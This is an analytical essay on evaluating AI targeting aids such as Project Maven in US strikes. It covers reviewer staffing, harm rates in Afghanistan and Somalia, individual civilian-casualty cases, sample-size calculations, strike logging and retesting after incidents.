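The earlier estimate for Minab was that reviewing the first day's 1,000 files at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Having two people review each file independently would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people.

The table gives the same calculation for two slower rates. One comes from a sworn declaration, quoted by Just Security, in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven workflows using the chatbot Grok had helped send munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The other is the average for the first 38 days.

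| Pace | Targets per day | Hours per day for one review | Reviewers, one per file | Reviewers, two per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the war | 1,000 | 500 | 63 | 125 |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 500 | 250 | 32 | 63 |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 171 | 22 | 43 |

These figures are minimums. Nobody checks files well for eight hours without a break. If six of the eight hours are productive, the first day takes 84 people for a single review and 167 for two. Writing alternative explanations and resolving conflicts would require more people.

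Some planned targets can be reviewed before the first day, though. Five people working eight-hour days could complete both reviews of 1,000 files in 25 working days. The naval compound in Minab had probably been on a target list for far longer than that. A building can change after its review, so someone should check it again shortly before the strike. If that check took five minutes per file (another invented figure), 1,000 files would take 83 hours, or a day's work for 11 people.

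The number of reviewers needed looks small next to the labour the software is supposed to save. Even 125 reviewers are about 6 percent of the roughly 2,000 people that one targeting cell did without in the Army's exercises with Maven. An armed force that accepts the claimed savings will find it hard to argue that it can't spare the reviewers.

Extra staff shorten the queue but not the review. A second reviewer adds little delay, since two people can work on the same file at once, but each target still waits half an hour, and a missile launcher may have moved by then. For targets that move, most of the preparation has to happen earlier, by mapping civilian sites and sending the no-strike list to aircraft. There may be little that reviewers can do in the last few minutes.

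A launcher about to fire creates a different kind of urgency from a plan to hit 1,000 targets in a day, because the planners chose that number and could have chosen a lower one or started the reviews sooner. If a force could use its own schedule to excuse a missing check, it could make almost any precaution infeasible by planning to attack faster. According to Just Security, none of the proposed legislation deals with the pace of AI-enabled operations.

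### How far to rely on targeting aids

The legal scholar Jimena Viveros Álvarez argues that AI systems have too many weaknesses for armed forces to rely on them for targeting. This view has good support. Shoker and Dorsey point out that developers optimise many language models for user engagement, which can encourage people to defer to the models. They also note that existing tests reveal little about how people use these models under stress or in a military hierarchy, and that operators can gradually lose the skills needed to catch errors. Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them, though the Israeli experiments suggest that military staff can also be averse to such advice.

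The argument is strongest for software that picks out people from weak signs, because nobody has a reliable set of answers to test it against, and weaker for software that only warns that a building now has a playground. The weaknesses of AI are not evidence that people do better without it, and the strikes in Kunduz and Uruzgan show how serious human targeting errors can be.

Probasco and colleagues, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would let armed forces use these systems with stronger safeguards. They recommend that commanders limit where and when an aid may operate, and that forces require training and repeated certification. This is more practical than giving up the systems, and it lets a force treat an image detector differently from a system that rates people. But certification is only reliable if the tests are good, and the West Point experiment suggests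 that a weak certificate could make reviewers less careful. These safeguards also need staff, and the Pentagon has been cutting those staff.

Crootof puts most of the blame on institutions. She compares Kunduz, Kabul and Minab and argues that the military already had the tools to prevent such errors but lacked the commitment to use them. The records mostly support her, since the label on the Minab school was wrong before Maven used it. She also cites a finding that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so the finding doesn't prove that caution improves results, but it is evidence that caution and mission success don't always conflict.

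She writes that AI can magnify old sources of error and create new ones. Her argument doesn't clear the software of blame, and she doesn't claim that it does. If an institution isn't checking its files properly, a tool that lets it use ten times as many will probably make things worse. That is a reason to hold the tool back until the checking improves, so while the staff cuts last, her position leads to much the same conclusion as Viveros Álvarez's.

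The main military argument for these aids is speed. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. Speed can protect people, for example by letting a force find a launcher before it fires at a city. David Deptula told the same outlet that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the decision to strike and AI that controls it. He doubts that counter-insurgency methods suit a war with China, and he includes the 2022 action plan in that doubt, although its drafters explicitly meant it for large wars too.

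Deptula's distinction helps separate an aid from an autonomous weapon, but it leaves out the case where a person formally decides and in practice approves whatever appears on the list. In Iran, the time saved seems to have gone mostly into more targets, although speed could just as well give reviewers more time per target. Just Security reports that the first day's total was ten times what staff could have processed before Maven.

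A limit on approvals would make the military keep some of that time for checking. At half an hour per file, one reviewer can check 16 files in a shift. If a command has 24 reviewers and requires two independent reviews of each target, it can approve 192 planned targets a day, plus any that staff have already reviewed and recently rechecked. To approve more, it would have to add reviewers or start earlier. Commanders would probably object to the limit, but it would give them a reason to want the civilian-protection staff back.

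## Checking whether harm falls once the system is in use

An aid can pass its tests and still lead to more civilian deaths, because tests can't fully reproduce how a force will use it. Staff may switch it off, trust it too much after it performs well for a month, or use the time it saves to attack more targets. Supporters also make claims that only results from the field could confirm. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven played no part in the 2021 Kabul strike, and that a member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten civilians killed would have lived if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the software. He may be right, but a single strike isn't enough evidence to tell.

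### The harm rate

The basic measure is the harm rate, which is the number of strikes that harmed civilians divided by total strikes. If eight of 200 strikes harmed civilians, the rate is 4 percent. The rate can fall while the number of harmful strikes rises, so evaluators need both figures.

A harm rate counts every harmful strike equally, so evaluators also need the number of deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) reported on two US attacks in Yemen in 2025. A harm rate would count those attacks the same as two strikes that each injured one passer-by.

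### Monthly monitoring in Afghanistan

The best-documented use of the rate comes from the war in Afghanistan, before AI targeting aids. The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, began tracking civilian harm in late 2008, originally to answer outside allegations. According to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, staff recorded each incident's date, time, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed in a spreadsheet. CNA periodically corrected the entries and used ISAF's data to check trends every month.

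In January 2011, CNA noticed that the rates were rising for several types of operation. It told ISAF about the trends and the factors behind them, and headquarters quickly changed how forces operated. The rates and the number of casualties went back down.

Some of that recovery might have happened anyway. Imagine a force that carries out 200 operations a month with a constant harm rate of 4 percent. It would average eight harmful operations a month, but by chance alone it would have 13 or more in about one month in 17. The next month would usually have fewer, whatever headquarters did. Chance is a less likely explanation for January 2011 because several types of operation got worse together, but CNA's account doesn't include the monthly figures.

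CNA also reports a longer-term improvement. In 2009, a team it led analysed incidents during the war, and ISAF responded with changes that included a revised directive on air strikes and new guidance for checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year and continued to fall. The rate per operation also fell where CNA could measure it, so the improvement didn't come only from fewer operations. This is encouraging, but CNA was judging the results of its own advice and had no comparison group.

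The rates showed where the problems were, but analysts had to read about the incidents to find the causes. For example, the 2009 guidance told commanders to limit air strikes on residential compounds. Analysts found that forces had become more careful about buildings but were still striking outdoor gatherings, so later guidance made clear that the same caution applied there. Similarly, if a force monitoring an AI aid sees the harm rate rise for strikes on vehicles, someone has to read the files to find out whether the software, the intelligence or the reviewers are responsible.

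CNA cautions that the rate also depends on the setting, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation, so a rise doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the force. These factors make it hard to isolate the effect of new software.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published the first public comparison of this kind, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). It uses Airwars's records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The figures below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

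| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

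Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

The harm rate also rose, from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to 31 or 32 of 153 (just over one in five), but these numbers are small. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about 17.

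The US also loosened its rules for strikes. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The Intercept (2020) dates the designation to March 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore includes some strikes under the looser rules, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of either Maven or the rule changes.

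The growth in strikes had also begun by then. The Intercept (2020) counted 38 US strikes in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Maven can't have started the growth, but it may have added to it, because it was meant to find more targets faster.

These official counts total 111 strikes for 2018 and 2019. Airwars counts 153 for nearly the same period because it includes strikes that the US military hasn't confirmed. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several armed forces operate in Somalia and that observers can mistake one country's strike for another's. Unconfirmed strikes may also be more likely to enter the records if they hurt someone, which would raise the apparent harm rate.

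The measured rate of civilian harm depends heavily on the standard of evidence. In early 2020, Airwars listed 280 confirmed and alleged US actions in Somalia since 2007, including ground raids. It also listed 61 events with alleged civilian harm, a rate of 22 percent. Only 31 of those events were confirmed by the US military or supported by at least two credible sources, which lowers the rate to 11 percent. The military's figures would give a much lower rate. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while the United States has admitted five deaths.

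The hardest problem is that the military hasn't disclosed which strikes used Maven's algorithms. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that a 2018 strike killed a woman and a child, and that the Pentagon's investigation of it became public. But the list of AI-assisted strikes is still classified, so outsiders can't tell whether this strike was one of them.

Maven's arrival at a base also doesn't mean that people used it. Katrina Manson said in an interview (Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) that the first algorithms in Somalia flickered on and off, marked everything and distracted the analysts, who quickly stopped using them. The analysts resumed only after Maven sent someone to work alongside them. Kraus adds that even after this, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. If a quarter of the later strikes had used Maven and it had halved the harm rate in those,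 the overall rate would have fallen only from about 14 to 12 percent.

The public record therefore doesn't support the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians. But the analysis doesn't establish that AI caused the rise, and it can't rule out a modest benefit that the looser rules outweighed. Shabibi similarly calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. *Rules of engagement*, Cullen's (2026) review of Manson's book, suggests that we shouldn't expect much benefit, because Maven's makers mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seem to have paid little attention to civilian casualties.

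### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's part in one strike is public. In 2019, the software detected a vehicle near Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Barisha, Syria, and the vehicle was then attacked. Shabibi writes that people had missed it because most US surveillance was focused on the compound, about 300 metres away. The attack killed two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The survivor, a man called Barakat, lost his right arm.

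The US military rejected Barakat's account of three labourers driving home. The strike counts towards the harm rate only if that account is true, because US forces would then have misidentified three civilians. The Pentagon's unreleased second review might show whether it is true.

In either case, Maven probably contributed to the attack, since the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed without the detection. A better detector can therefore increase harm by giving people more vehicles to misjudge, even if it makes no more detection errors. The detection would have protected US troops if the men had been fighters on their way to the compound. Evaluators can't weigh these effects without knowing how often each occurs, and Maven's role at Barisha became public only seven years later.

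### How many strikes a fair comparison needs

Suppose an aid really does halve the harm rate, from 4 to 2 percent. An evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the change (80 percent power) and accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none (the 5 percent significance level). If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of strikes needed in each period is approximately:

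*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 strikes before the change and the same number after it. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

US forces carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, nearly twice the previous record of 63 in 2019, according to DeCamp (2026), *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*. The last column of the table shows how long each period would have to last at that pace.

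| Change in the harm rate | Strikes needed in each period | Years at 124 strikes a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 14% to 7%, starting near Somalia's earlier rate | 300 | 2.4 |
| From 4% to 2% | 1,140 | 9 |
| From 4% to 3.2%, a fall of a fifth | 8,500 | 69 |
| From 4% to 3.66%, if half of misidentifications disappear | 50,000 | 400 |

The last row assumes that misidentification causes 17 percent of harmful strikes, the share at the sites The New York Times visited in Iraq and Syria. Halving these errors would be a major achievement for an aid, but it would barely change the overall harm rate. If investigators recorded the cause of each incident, the evaluator could compare misidentifications alone (0.68 percent of strikes before and 0.34 percent after) and would need about 6,900 strikes in each period, which is still many but far fewer than 50,000.

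The comparison in Somalia had only 64 strikes in the first period. Even if the true harm rate had halved, the comparison would have had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting the change.

A change in the mix of strikes can distort the overall rate of civilian harm, however many strikes are counted. Just Security distinguishes US strikes on selected members of al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, from strikes in defence of Somali forces. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 percent of the first kind harm civilians and 25 percent of the second. If defensive strikes went from a quarter of all strikes to three quarters, the overall rate would rise from about 14 to 21 percent, as much as it did in Somalia, although neither kind had become more dangerous. The evaluator should compare harm rates separately for each kind of strike.

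The quality of the casualty records also has to stay the same. If investigators found 80 percent of harmful strikes in one period and 40 percent in the next, the rate would appear to halve even if the true rate hadn't changed. This is a practical concern. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible harm in 2025. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's casualty report for that year leaves dozens of victims unaccounted for.

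A better design is to introduce a new safeguard in stages and choose at random which units get it first. Evaluators can then compare units with and without it over the same months, so a change in the rules or the enemy's tactics is likely to affect both groups. It is too late to do this for Maven as a whole, which is already in use across the US military, but a force could still do it for future warnings or checks.

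Faulty target files are more common than civilian harm, so evaluators can also track them by repeating the random checks suggested for Minab, this time on approved targets. If 20 percent of the files were outdated or poorly supported before a change and 10 percent after it, about 200 files from each period would be enough to detect the improvement. Better files don't prove that fewer civilians are dying, but evaluators can use this check to spot problems within weeks.

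### What to log for each strike

In February 2024, a US strike in al-Qaim, Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near the parked car it hit. US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command later said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. When reporters for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) asked whether AI had contributed to al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described.

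Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, told The Independent (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026) that this implies the military isn't keeping a record of its targeting assessments. The records may instead exist, but nobody has connected them to the casualty file. Either way, nobody can calculate a harm rate for AI-assisted strikes. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they don't examine the technology used to choose targets.

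A yes-or-no box for AI would be better than nothing, but it couldn't distinguish software that proposed the target from software that translated one message in the file. For each strike, the log should contain:

- the time, place, unit, type of strike and rules in force, as well as who or what the intended target was
- every AI component that contributed, its exact version, and what it displayed, including confidence scores and warnings
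- the target file and images as they were at the moment of approval, with the age and source of each fact
- what each reviewer opened, when they opened it, what they decided and why they overruled any warning
- the damage estimate, the video from before and after the strike, and any later report of harm, with "no evidence either way" recorded separately from "no civilians harmed"
- the cause of any harm, so that evaluators can separate misidentification from civilians whom nobody noticed near a real target

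Staff should keep the same records for targets they considered and rejected. A log of strikes alone could miss much of the good an aid does because it would not include, for example, an attack on a school that the aid's warning stopped.

Some of this labelling already exists. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles much of the US military's imagery, has created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made by AI. The label would have to stay with the information in the target file and the strike record. Storing full logs takes money and staff time, and commanders have good reasons to keep details of units and sources secret. But evaluators with security clearance could examine the logs, and the military could publish yearly totals of strikes and civilian harm, separated by whether each kind of aid was used.

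### From a new incident to a retest

With complete logs, a new incident is much easier to turn into a test case than an old one, because the evaluator can use the original inputs instead of making stand-ins. The response could follow five steps:

1. As soon as a plausible report of harm arrives, staff preserve the log, the images and the exact version of the software.
2. The force stops using the suspect function in similar conditions, or requires people to verify its output from separate evidence.
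3. An evaluator builds a case that ends before the strike, along with variants, and hides some of them from the developer.
4. The evaluator runs the preserved version. If it repeats the error, the developer has a fault to fix. If it gives a sound answer, the evaluator tests the reviewers and the connections between databases.
5. After any fix, the evaluator runs the new cases and all the old ones, because retraining can solve one problem and create another.

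Kwik argues for repeated assessment because some failures appear only in use. In his hypothetical example, drones react wrongly to a clothing pattern, and several platoons in one region report similar incidents over a month. With a shared log, someone could connect the second incident to the first and stop the other platoons from using the drones there. Kwik accepts that some first accidents are unavoidable but thinks forces can prevent many repeats.

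The process has to start before the official investigation ends. At the average pace of targeting in the first 38 days in Iran, a fault that affected one target in 1,000 would recur about every three days. The Pentagon still had not published its report on Minab nearly eight months after the strike.

A force should retest an aid after incidents, and also when the aid moves to a new region, gets a new data source or has a component replaced. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude, for example, meant that earlier test results for Maven's summaries no longer described the model in use. A force could also retest when the harm rate exceeds a limit that officials set in advance, with some allowance for bad months that occur by chance. Someone outside the unit that wants a suspended function back should decide whether the new scores are good enough to restore it.
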